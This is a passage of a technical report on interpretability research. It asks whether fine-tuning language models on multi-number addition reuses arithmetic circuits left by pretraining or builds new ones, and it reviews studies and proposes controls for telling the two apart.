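Researchers can test what pretraining contributes without knowing a model's original circuit. They train a second model with the same architecture on the same questions, starting from random weights (training from scratch), and compare it with the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning reuses structure left by pretraining, the pretrained model should learn faster or arrive at a different solution. If pretraining left nothing useful, the two models should learn at about the same rate and in much the same way.

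Final accuracy alone can't show whether fine-tuning reused an existing circuit, since Saunshi and colleagues' small transformers learned to add as many as 32 numbers from random weights. Faster learning from pretrained weights is also ambiguous. Pretraining also teaches a model to read the question, gives it a vector for each number, and leaves its weights in a range that trains well. Any of these could speed up learning even if the model had to learn an addition circuit from scratch.

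### Adding 15 and 93 with waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, compared training from pretrained weights with training from scratch on sums of two numbers. They used GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters) and questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, so that every answer was a single token. After fine-tuning, the pretrained model got 99.74% of the test questions right.

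They found that the tuned model's scores for the possible answers are roughly a sum of a few waves. In an idealised version, a wave with period $T$ changes the score of answer $n$ to the question $a + b$ in proportion to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\,(n - a - b)}{T}\right)$$

A wave with period $T$ is largest when the candidate answer $n$ is correct or differs from the correct answer by a multiple of $T$, so a wave with period 2 separates even answers from odd ones. These periodic parts of a model's activity are called Fourier features. The strongest short periods in GPT-2-XL were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

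| Period | 15 | 93 | Sum | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Odd | Odd | Even | 106, 108, 110 |
| 5 | Remainder 0 | Remainder 3 | Remainder 3 | 103, 108, 113 |
| 10 | Ends in 5 | Ends in 3 | Ends in 8 | 98, 108, 118 |
| Very long, such as 520 | Fairly small | Larger | Around 108 | All numbers near 108 |

Adding the period-2.5 wave to the period-5 wave makes the scores more selective. On its own, the period-5 wave gives 107 and 109 a score of 0.31, compared with 1 for 108. The period-2.5 wave gives them −0.81, so their combined score is −0.5, as it is for every number that doesn't differ from 108 by a multiple of 5. If all four short waves are equally strong, numbers ending in 8 score 4 and no other number scores above 0.81.

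The short waves can't distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. The model needs the long waves for that, but they can be quite inaccurate. If the long waves peak at 105, the nearest number ending in 8 is still 108. If they peak at 102, the model answers 98, which is off by 10. A model with only the long waves would answer 105 in the first case, which is off by 3.

Zhou and colleagues tested this account by filtering long or short waves out of the layers' outputs. The table shows the tuned model's accuracy after this filtering.

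| Waves removed | From the MLP layers | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short (period of about 10 or less) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing the long waves from the MLP layers led to answers that were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from attention led only to errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes remainders. However, the filters only show which layers write each wave, so an attention head could be copying a remainder that an earlier MLP layer computed.

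In the wave code, a third number adds another rotation. With period 10, each unit is worth 36 degrees, so 12, 7 and 5 sit at 72, 252 and 180 degrees. These add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which represents a last digit of 4, as in 24. No carry is needed, but the model still has to combine three angles instead of two. A mechanism that rotates one number by another would have to run twice, so the model would still need a second adder.

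### The same network without pretraining

GPT-2-XL trained from scratch got 94.44% of the 3,420 test questions right. It made about 190 errors, compared with 9 for the pretrained model, even though it went through the training data 500 times and the pretrained model only 50 times. Its wrong answers were all within 2 of the correct one. Neither its embeddings (the vectors for the individual tokens) nor its layers' outputs showed the short waves, and a single MLP layer, layer 40, determined the answer. Pretraining therefore led to a different solution as well as a more accurate one.

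Part of the difference in the waves may come from how Zhou and colleagues measured them. They used the model's table of output vectors to convert each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. If that table has a period of 10, even an arbitrary output will tend to produce scores with a period of 10. The filtering experiments are better evidence because they show that the tuned model's accuracy depends on the waves.

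The most informative experiment used GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained entirely from scratch, it got only 53.95% of the test questions right. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, froze them, and trained all the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds, and the model learned much faster.

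This second model's layers started out random, so they could not have contained an adder from pretraining. Pretraining supplied only the representation of numbers, and training built an adder that used it. In this report's terms, the adder is a new formation with reused inputs. GPT-2 normally uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn its final vector into token scores, so the transplant probably supplied the representation of the answers too.

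A pretrained model can therefore learn faster, reach higher accuracy and find a different solution without reusing any circuit for addition. The reverse transplant would test whether the pretrained layers also help, by keeping them, replacing the number embeddings with random vectors and measuring how fast the model learns.

Separate evidence suggests that some pretrained models already add with waves. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and Phi-2 four worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning either model. The outputs of both models' layers contained waves with the same short periods, and most of their errors were multiples of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). This makes it plausible that fine-tuning on two-number sums strengthens an existing mechanism. But they describe GPT-2-XL's layer outputs only after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of the mechanism that model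 had before.

### Four numbers, from the highest digit down

The closest comparison for longer sums comes from *Shattered Compositionality*, in which Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained models to add four numbers between 0 and 999. Their main model was a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained from scratch. It learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units, which is the reverse of how people do written addition. The pretrained Pythia-1B, which got none of these sums right before fine-tuning, also learned the higher digits first. It did not reach 100% accuracy within its limit of 200,000 updates.

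We can't tell from this study whether pretraining made learning faster or slower, because it didn't include a Pythia-1B trained from scratch. The small model needed only about 60,000 updates of the same batch size, but the two runs differed in many ways besides pretraining. Pythia-1B is about 100 times larger, and its learning rate was ten times lower. When the researchers trained models of 20 and 100 million parameters from scratch, the larger ones also needed more updates. Pythia also uses rotary encoding for token positions. A small model with rotary encoding, trained from scratch to write its answers in reverse, still hadn't learned the units digit after 2 million updates.

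It does offer an explanation for the order, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. Suppose the first of four random numbers ends in 7. The sum is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the last digits of the other numbers are also random. The mutual information between one input's units digit and the answer's units digit is therefore zero, and the same is true of the tens and hundreds. The answer's thousands digit does depend on the first number, since a first number in the 900s makes a high total more likely. This pattern is the easiest to find early in training.

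The other digits become easier to predict once the model knows something about the carries. If the four units digits add up to less than 10, so that nothing is carried, and one of them is 7, the answer must end in 7, 8 or 9. Writing $a_i$ for a digit of the first number, $e_i$ for the digit of the answer in the same column and $c_{i-1}$ for the carry out of that column, the paper proves that

$$I(a_i;\, e_i) = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad I(a_i;\, e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0$$

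for the hundreds, tens and units. The thousands digit is itself the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it exposes the pattern in the hundreds. Getting the hundreds exactly right requires the carry out of the tens, and so on down to the units.

To test this, the researchers trained small models on answers whose thousands digit was random. When the answers were written in reverse, the models did no better than chance on the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of updates. They also failed when the answers were correct but training ignored errors in the thousands digit, so the noise in the random answers was not the cause. The dependence on higher digits is not always this strict. When the answers were in normal order and the hundreds digit was random, a model still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long.

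If this explanation is right, a shared learning order is weak evidence that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, because the training data contain the same patterns whatever weights the model starts with. Multiplying a long number by a single digit also shows how much the data matter. The units digit of the answer depends on only two input digits, and the small models learned it early, while learning the other digits from the highest down.

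Reweighting could produce the same order. A pretrained adder that estimates 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 with a typical error of 200 would often get the thousands digit of 1,740 right and rarely the units. If fine-tuning reduced the error to 20 and then to 2, the digits would become reliable from the highest down, although the mechanism had only become more precise. The small model's errors did shrink this way, clustering more tightly around the correct total, even though it had no pretrained adder.

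If fine-tuning reused the short waves that Zhou and colleagues found, the model should learn the digits in a different order. With a good period-10 wave but a poor estimate of the total, it would get the last digit right first. GPT-J makes errors of this kind, where the answer is off by a multiple of 10 and the last digit is still correct. Levy and Geva found similar errors in Llama-3-8B on sums of seven numbers, so pretrained models can have this pattern on longer sums. Pythia-1B instead learned the higher digits first, which is mild evidence that it did not start with a working mechanism for the last digit of a four-number sum. It may still have had a mechanism for two-number sums that it couldn't apply to four numbers.

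### How small a change is enough?

Another way to estimate what pretraining contributed is to restrict fine-tuning and see how much of the improvement remains. If a very small change to the weights is enough, the pretrained model could presumably already do most of the computation. Wang and colleagues compared LoRA of different ranks with full fine-tuning in Pythia-1.4B. Rank 2 trains about 0.11% as many parameters as the model has, and rank 32 about 1.75%.

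| Task | Untuned | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.75% | 90.0% | 94.25% | 96.25% | 95.75% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 67.1% | 79.6% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 84.1% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
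| Two steps, such as (61 − 45) × 45 | 0.9% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 64.7% | – |

Rank 2 achieved 89% of the gain from full fine-tuning on addition and subtraction but only 68% on number sequences, so extra capacity mattered more for sequences. On the two-step task, rank 2 raised accuracy by almost 59 percentage points, and using sixteen times as many parameters added only another 5.

These results fit reuse, but training only 0.11% of the parameters doesn't rule out a new circuit. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, that is about 1.6 million trained numbers, and Sah's hand-built arithmetic circuit needs only 1.33 million non-zero weights. The low rank is a tighter restriction. A rank-2 change to a matrix can respond to only two directions in its input and write along only two in its output, so Sah's circuit would probably not fit. But every adapted matrix has such a change, and their effects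 can build up over 24 layers.

The small benefit from higher ranks on the two-step task isn't decisive either. It suggests that something other than the number of trained parameters limited the model, such as the amount of training data, but it doesn't show that the model had little to learn. The size of the change to the weights, such as the 0.2% change in weight norm in Kruthoff's carrying model, is a similarly poor guide to how much the model had to learn.

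An older method starts from a model that researchers have already tuned and asks how much of the change they can undo. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduced it under the name of model grafting. It takes the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and replaces a selected subset of them with their tuned values $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. If $\gamma$ is 1 for every weight in the subset and 0 for all others, the grafted model is

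$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The aim is to find a very small subset that still gives the grafted model nearly the full performance of the tuned one. The idea resembles model stitching, which joins some layers of one model to the remaining layers of another, but grafting can pick out individual weights anywhere in the network. Sun and colleagues' later weight patching instead swaps in whole components.

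Grafting could show which of the tuned Pythia's changes matter for three-number questions, but not whether they form a new circuit. For example, if one grafted Sah's circuit onto the version of Granite in which that circuit was switched off, the grafted region would be tiny and account for the whole gain in accuracy, yet it would contain an entirely new arithmetic circuit.

The evidence for reuse would be more convincing if training far fewer parameters also improved accuracy. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, and randomly chosen ones are unlikely to be in the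 right places to form an adder. If training 100 random parameters in Pythia 2.8B raised its accuracy on three-number questions from 0.9% to around 20%, the improvement would be hard to explain unless most of the mechanism was already present.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

The number of trainable parameters sets only an upper limit on how much a model learns in training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much it actually learns. They distinguish eliciting a capability, where fine-tuning brings out structure that was already present, from teaching one that the model lacked. A model can have an accuracy of 0.9% before tuning in either case, but eliciting a latent capability should take much less information than teaching a missing one.

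Their measure treats each training answer as a message. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2, the answer costs 1 bit to encode. At a probability of 1/256, it costs 8 bits. The researcher records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it, adds up these costs over the first pass through the data, and subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length is

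$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ the finished model's average cost on new questions.

Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 questions. Both start at a loss of 8 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit, but one improves almost immediately and the other gradually.

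| | Improves at once | Improves gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the answers during training | 8 bits, then 4, then 1 each | Falls evenly from 8 bits to 1 |
| Total cost | 1,010 bits | 4,500 bits |
| Cost of 1,000 new answers afterwards | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Excess description length | 10 bits | 3,500 bits |

The two models could have identical accuracy before and after training. The measure also excludes memorisation that doesn't help with new questions. If the training answers were random, the loss on each would be about the same as the loss on a new random answer after training, so the excess would be close to zero.

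*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models on several kinds of task, including arithmetic. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

This measurement would be easy to make for three-number sums, since it needs only the training loss from the first pass and the finished model's loss on new questions. Stolfo and colleagues' tuned Pythia still got most three-number questions wrong after two passes through the training data, which looks more like teaching than like the quickest cases of elicitation. But the final accuracy doesn't show when the model improved, and most of the improvement could have come in the first few hundred questions.

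Some of the early improvement may be unrelated to arithmetic. If an untuned model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, its loss on the correct answer is 15.6 bits. Once it has learned that the answer is a number from 1 to 300, the loss falls to 8.2 bits, even if it can't add. Donoway and colleagues discuss this effect and distinguish between learning a format, which produces a brief early change, and learning a capability.

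The result also depends on the training method. With a very low learning rate, even a model that needs only a slight adjustment will use a lot of bits to encode many of the answers before it improves. Donoway and colleagues state that they measure how well a particular training algorithm compresses the answers, not what the model represents internally.

A low excess description length therefore wouldn't show that the model reused a circuit. GPT-2-small learned addition much faster with pretrained embeddings, so its excess description length might well be low if someone measured it, but its other layers started out random and it had to build its adder from them. A high value would be ambiguous too, because connecting existing parts might take many examples. Excess description length can measure how much task-relevant information the model was missing, but we have to look inside the model to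 find out whether the missing piece was a component, a connection or a number code.

### Random networks that learn arithmetic

When a pretrained model learns arithmetic with only a small change to its weights, that doesn't prove that pretraining left an arithmetic circuit in it. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that transformers can learn arithmetic even when training changes only their embeddings and the layers in between keep their random weights. If random layers can do arithmetic given suitable inputs, mostly frozen pretrained layers might do so too, even if pretraining left no arithmetic circuit in them.

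Random layers already compute a huge number of arbitrary functions. Training the embeddings amounts to searching for number vectors on which some of those functions happen to give useful results. This would look like rewiring, because the frozen components only receive new inputs, even though no pretraining built those components. Showing that frozen components can do arithmetic therefore doesn't show that pretraining prepared them for it.

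Yu and Ananiadou found that LoRA in a single attention layer was enough for a large gain while all the MLP weights stayed frozen. The objection weakens this evidence, because frozen random MLP layers might also have helped somewhat. It applies less to their pruning test, in which keeping the neurons they had identified as important worked far better than keeping the same number at random. If any frozen neurons would have worked, the choice of neurons should have mattered much less.

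It is less clear how far the objection applies to Wang and colleagues' LoRA results. Training the embeddings lets the vector for each number change freely. For the 521 number tokens in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, that would be about 400,000 adjustable values in GPT-2-small. LoRA in the layers keeps the pretrained number embeddings fixed and allows only slight changes to each matrix. Random layers with random number vectors might do much worse under those restrictions.

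Pretraining is still relevant despite this objection. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch, all its weights, including the embeddings, were free to change, but it still got nearly half of the two-number sums wrong. A randomly initialized network may be able to learn a task in principle and still fail to find the solution from 27,400 examples.

Wang and colleagues used a randomly initialised model as a control when testing the stability of their circuits, but they compared LoRA ranks only on the pretrained model. Training rank-2 LoRA on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1.4B, once with random embeddings and once with the pretrained ones, would show how much of the increase from 0.9% to 59.6% on the two-step task depends on the pretrained layers.

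## Controls needed to tell new structure from reused structure

Before-and-after comparisons usually assume that a model has one circuit for a task and that the method finds it. If several circuits explain the model's answers equally well, the method may find one before tuning and another afterwards, even if tuning changed nothing.

### Many circuits for the same answers

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for a good explanation single out one explanation, a property called identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 valid ways to interpret each circuit's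 neurons as logic gates.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where changing a neuron had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks were more ambiguous. When they widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a language model, which does many things with the same neurons, may be less ambiguous than its size suggests.

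Suppose two attention heads both bring the 5 in 12 + 7 + 5 to the last token, and a circuit needs only one of them. If the circuit-finding method keeps one head before fine-tuning and the other afterwards, the comparison will show a lost connection and a new one, although both heads did the same thing all along. The algorithm can also be ambiguous. A model that computes both 12 + 7 and 7 + 5 could reach 24 from either partial sum, and Polyakov and colleagues could decode both kinds of partial sum in Pythia-12B.

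Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model saw a sequence of random words, then saw its beginning again and had to continue it. They varied only how common the words were in the pretraining data, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, as if the models had specialised. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most groups shared kept at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Even repeated extractions with equally common words produced different circuits.

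The same tests can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The circuits for copying and recall differed in both function and edges. However, the tests treat each MLP layer as a single unit, so they could miss two groups of neurons doing different jobs in the same layer. In GPT-J, arithmetic and factual recall use different groups of neurons in the same layer.

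These results make the changed edges in Pythia-1.4B weaker evidence of a new arithmetic circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested EAP-IG, the method that Wang and colleagues used. In models above 160 million parameters, the circuits it found recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size found by ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by patching them, recovered 79–99%. Wang and colleagues kept about twice as many edges, so their circuits may recover more.

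### Shared parts and shared function

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small by running each circuit on the other's task. In one pair, the first circuit names the country for a capital city, and the second names the category for a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits' nodes had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Two circuits for choosing a larger number, one in price ranges and one in number sequences, had a similar node overlap of 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task.

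Overlap and transfer were strongly correlated across all pairs of tasks (0.86), which is unsurprising because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that moderate overlap predicts little about transfer, partly because some edges matter far more than others. The category circuit was also much larger than the rest, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

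The closest arithmetic case is in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, where Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted separate circuits for two-number and three-number sums from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gets about 97% of both kinds of sum right. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, and about 53% of the edges in one were also in the other (converted from a Jaccard similarity of 0.36). Circuits from two halves of the same set of questions share about 73% of their edges, and random circuits share about 5%.

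| Circuit from | Faithfulness on two-number sums | Faithfulness on three-number sums |
|---|---|---|
| Two-number sums | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Three-number sums | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The two-number circuit works just as well on three-number sums, although comparing only the edges would suggest that nearly half of the three-number circuit is specific to three numbers. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, because elsewhere it gives the same two tasks as an example where only the three-number circuit works on both. With EAP, a cruder way of scoring edges, the two-number circuit scored slightly lower on three-number sums, at 0.83 against 0.91. The faithfulness score also compares the correct answer with the answer to an unrelated sum, so a circuit could score well by getting the answer only roughly right.

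Conversely, two circuits can share most of their parts but work differently. In Quirke and colleagues' networks, nodes that originally added two digits also learned to subtract them.

Transfer tests can also mislead if they keep more of the model than the circuit contains. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that aren't part of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges. Suppose a circuit for 12 + 7 + 5 includes the head that carries 19 but omits its edge to the later component that adds 5. Keeping all of the head's outgoing edges restores the missing one, so the circuit appears to work without the one edge that could show rewiring.

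### When another component takes over

If researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate by contributing more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. Khan and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B has a backup of this kind for the third number in a sum.

If the untuned model already had a backup adder that contributes only when the main one fails, disabling the main one may barely lower accuracy, which can make it look as if tuning built a new adder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tuned model gets 40% of three-number sums right, and that disabling the neurons the untuned model used for two-number sums lowers this to 36%. If disabling the backup as well lowers accuracy to 5%, the tuned model was still using old parts.

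One can check whether the list of neurons is incomplete by first disabling those neurons in the untuned model and testing it on two-number sums. If accuracy hardly falls there either, the list is incomplete, and the result in the tuned model doesn't show whether its adder is new.

### Circuits that vary with the question

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided two-number addition into 64 types of question by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each type, Sun scored every edge in Gemma-2-2b, then compared the edge rankings across types. Linking types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Questions with a much longer first number, such as 1234 + 5, fell into a different group from those with a much longer second number, such as 5 + 1234. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed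 a single group.

Swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. Sun concludes that the model does not treat addition as commutative. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether the circuits differed in function, so the difference in accuracy supports this conclusion more directly than the edge rankings do.

If a researcher extracted the untuned circuit from questions like 1234 + 5 and the tuned circuit from questions like 5 + 1234, they could attribute to fine-tuning a difference that existed before it. Comparing two-number sums with three-number sums carries a similar risk. Matching the last step would help, for example by comparing 12 + 7 + 5 with 19 + 5.

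A circuit extracted from a mix of questions can also be faithful while combining two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mix of addition questions and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Stolfo and colleagues' 29 templates mix all four arithmetic operations, so the fine-tuned Pythia could use an adder it had before fine-tuning for some questions and a new mechanism for others. One circuit extracted from all the questions would not separate the two.

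### Testing a tuned Pythia: which neurons overlap

The tests below are for a model such as Pythia 2.8B, tuned on sums of three numbers. One would begin by ranking the MLP neurons by their effect on the answer in three conditions:

- the untuned model on two-number sums
- the tuned model on two-number sums
- the tuned model on three-number sums

The main comparison, between the untuned model on two-number sums and the tuned model on three-number sums, changes both the model and the question. Testing the tuned model on two-number sums helps separate these changes. If the neurons it uses there match the untuned model's but differ from those it uses for three-number sums, the difference comes from the question and not from damage to the old skill. All three neuron rankings should use questions that the model answers correctly, which excludes the untuned model on three-number sums.

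Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons and the comparison uses the top 400. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Shared neurons in the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Untuned model on two numbers, tuned model on three | 40% |
| Two random sets of neurons | 10% |
| Untuned model on two numbers, repeated with new questions | 45% |

Two random sets would share 40 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. These sets share 160, or 40%, which looks like clear evidence of reuse. But someone else could take the 60% that differ as evidence that tuning built a mostly new circuit.

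This second conclusion is weak because, in the repeat, 55% of the top neurons change when the questions do, even without any training. The gap between 40% and 45% is therefore weak evidence about whether tuning changed the circuit.

Some neurons may affect almost every answer, so the repeat does not show that the shared neurons are specific to arithmetic. To check, one would tune another copy of the model on an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, and compare its top neurons on that task with the untuned model's two-number neurons. If the two sets share 12%, the 40% is good evidence of reuse, because it is 85% of the way from the unrelated level to the repeat level. If they share 38%, the 40% is only 29% of the way, and most of the overlap is unrelated to arithmetic.

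Stolfo and colleagues ranked neurons this way only in GPT-J, where the highest-ranked neurons overlapped well above chance even between arithmetic and repeating a number.

### Disabling the old neurons

The next test disables the untuned model's two-number neurons in the tuned model and measures accuracy on three-number sums. Replacing their outputs with averages is better than replacing them with zeros, because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from them. The control disables an equal number of other neurons with similar scores in the tuned model.

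The neurons could matter after tuning but have a new function, so one would also compare what they respond to and which answers they promote before and after tuning. Suppose a neuron fires for results between 150 and 180, like the one in Llama-3-8B. If tuning makes it fire for partial results in the same range, and it still promotes the same numbers, it has the same function with a new input. If it now responds to the third number instead, its function has changed.

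Nobody seems to have published this ablation for a model tuned on three-number sums. The closest experiments are Yu and Ananiadou's pruning, which used two-number questions, and Kong and colleagues' removal of shared edges, which used a language task.

### Copying activations both ways

Copying activations between the pretrained and fine-tuned models can distinguish reweighting from rewiring, which disabling neurons cannot do. One would copy the output of each stage in turn (the first addition, the head that carries 19 and the late adder) and find the first stage where copying changes accuracy. Prakash and colleagues did this for entity tracking, but in only one direction.

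The table shows the expected result of each test in clear-cut cases, assuming that a model that reuses old parts for three numbers reuses its two-number adder.

| Test | Reweighting | Rewiring | New formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the untuned model's two-number neurons and the tuned model's three-number neurons | Close to the repeat level | Close to the repeat level for the adder, perhaps lower elsewhere | Close to the level for an unrelated task |
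| Disabling the two-number neurons in the tuned model | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| What the important neurons respond to | The same as before, more strongly or precisely | The same numbers as before, but from a new source | Something no neuron responded to before |
| Copying from tuned to untuned: first stage that helps | The first addition, with larger gains later | The head that carries 19 | The new component |
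| Copying from untuned to tuned: first stage that causes a loss | The first addition, with larger losses later | The head that carries 19 | The new component |
| Tuning again with other seeds | Mostly the same neurons | The same adder, perhaps with other heads supplying it | More variation in which neurons matter |

No single row is decisive. If tuning gave the old neurons a new function, the first two rows would suggest reuse, and only the third would show the change. If the untuned model had a weak three-number circuit separate from its two-number adder, the first two rows would suggest that tuning created a new one. Copying should then reveal the old circuit, because even the first addition would help. A failed copy could also mean that the two models represent 19 differently.

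### What to repeat

Repeating the analysis on other samples of questions shows how much the results vary when the model stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted each circuit three times with new words and recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. The same rule would work for neurons. To estimate the uncertainty in a given circuit's accuracy, Rai and colleagues resampled the test questions 2,000 times. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the resulting variation, which was between 1.3 and 3.1 percentage points for arithmetic. The true uncertainty is larger because this range does not include variation from extracting the circuit or tuning the model again.

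Repeating fine-tuning with other training seeds shows whether a result holds in general or only for one tuned model. Stolfo and colleagues' comparison uses a single tuned Pythia. Wang and colleagues' five-run averages are for accuracy, so they don't show how much the circuits vary. If five tuned models all depend on the same neurons that the pretrained model already used for arithmetic, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each model depends on different new neurons, that would suggest that a new circuit formed. Similar new neurons across models would not rule this out, because the pretrained weights could cause a new circuit to form in the same place every time.

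A randomly initialised model has no addition circuit to reuse, so it can show how often the tests detect reuse falsely. Researchers would rank its neurons by their effect on its output for two-number sums, train it on three-number sums, and rank them again. If 35% of the top neurons were the same in both rankings, the overlap might arise because neurons with large weights affect the output both before and after training. Disabling the neurons that ranked highest before training would give a similar baseline for the ablation. Wang and colleagues used a randomly initialised model only in their stability test.

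The model tuned on an unrelated task is a useful control for the ablation as well as the overlap. If disabling the two-number neurons harms its ability to name capitals as much as it harms three-number sums in the arithmetic model, those neurons probably support language processing in general. Researchers can also use this model to measure how much the two-number circuit changes even when fine-tuning doesn't involve arithmetic. None of the arithmetic studies seems to have included this control.

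The tests should also give the right answer when we already know it. One such case is Sah's compiled circuit, whose arithmetic is certainly new. For reweighting, one could double the output of the untuned model's two-number neurons by hand and check that the tests do not detect a new circuit.

Tuning several copies of Pythia would take only about an hour each, but extracting circuits takes much more compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters. It therefore makes sense to start by disabling the two-number neurons, which requires ranking neurons but not searching through the edges.
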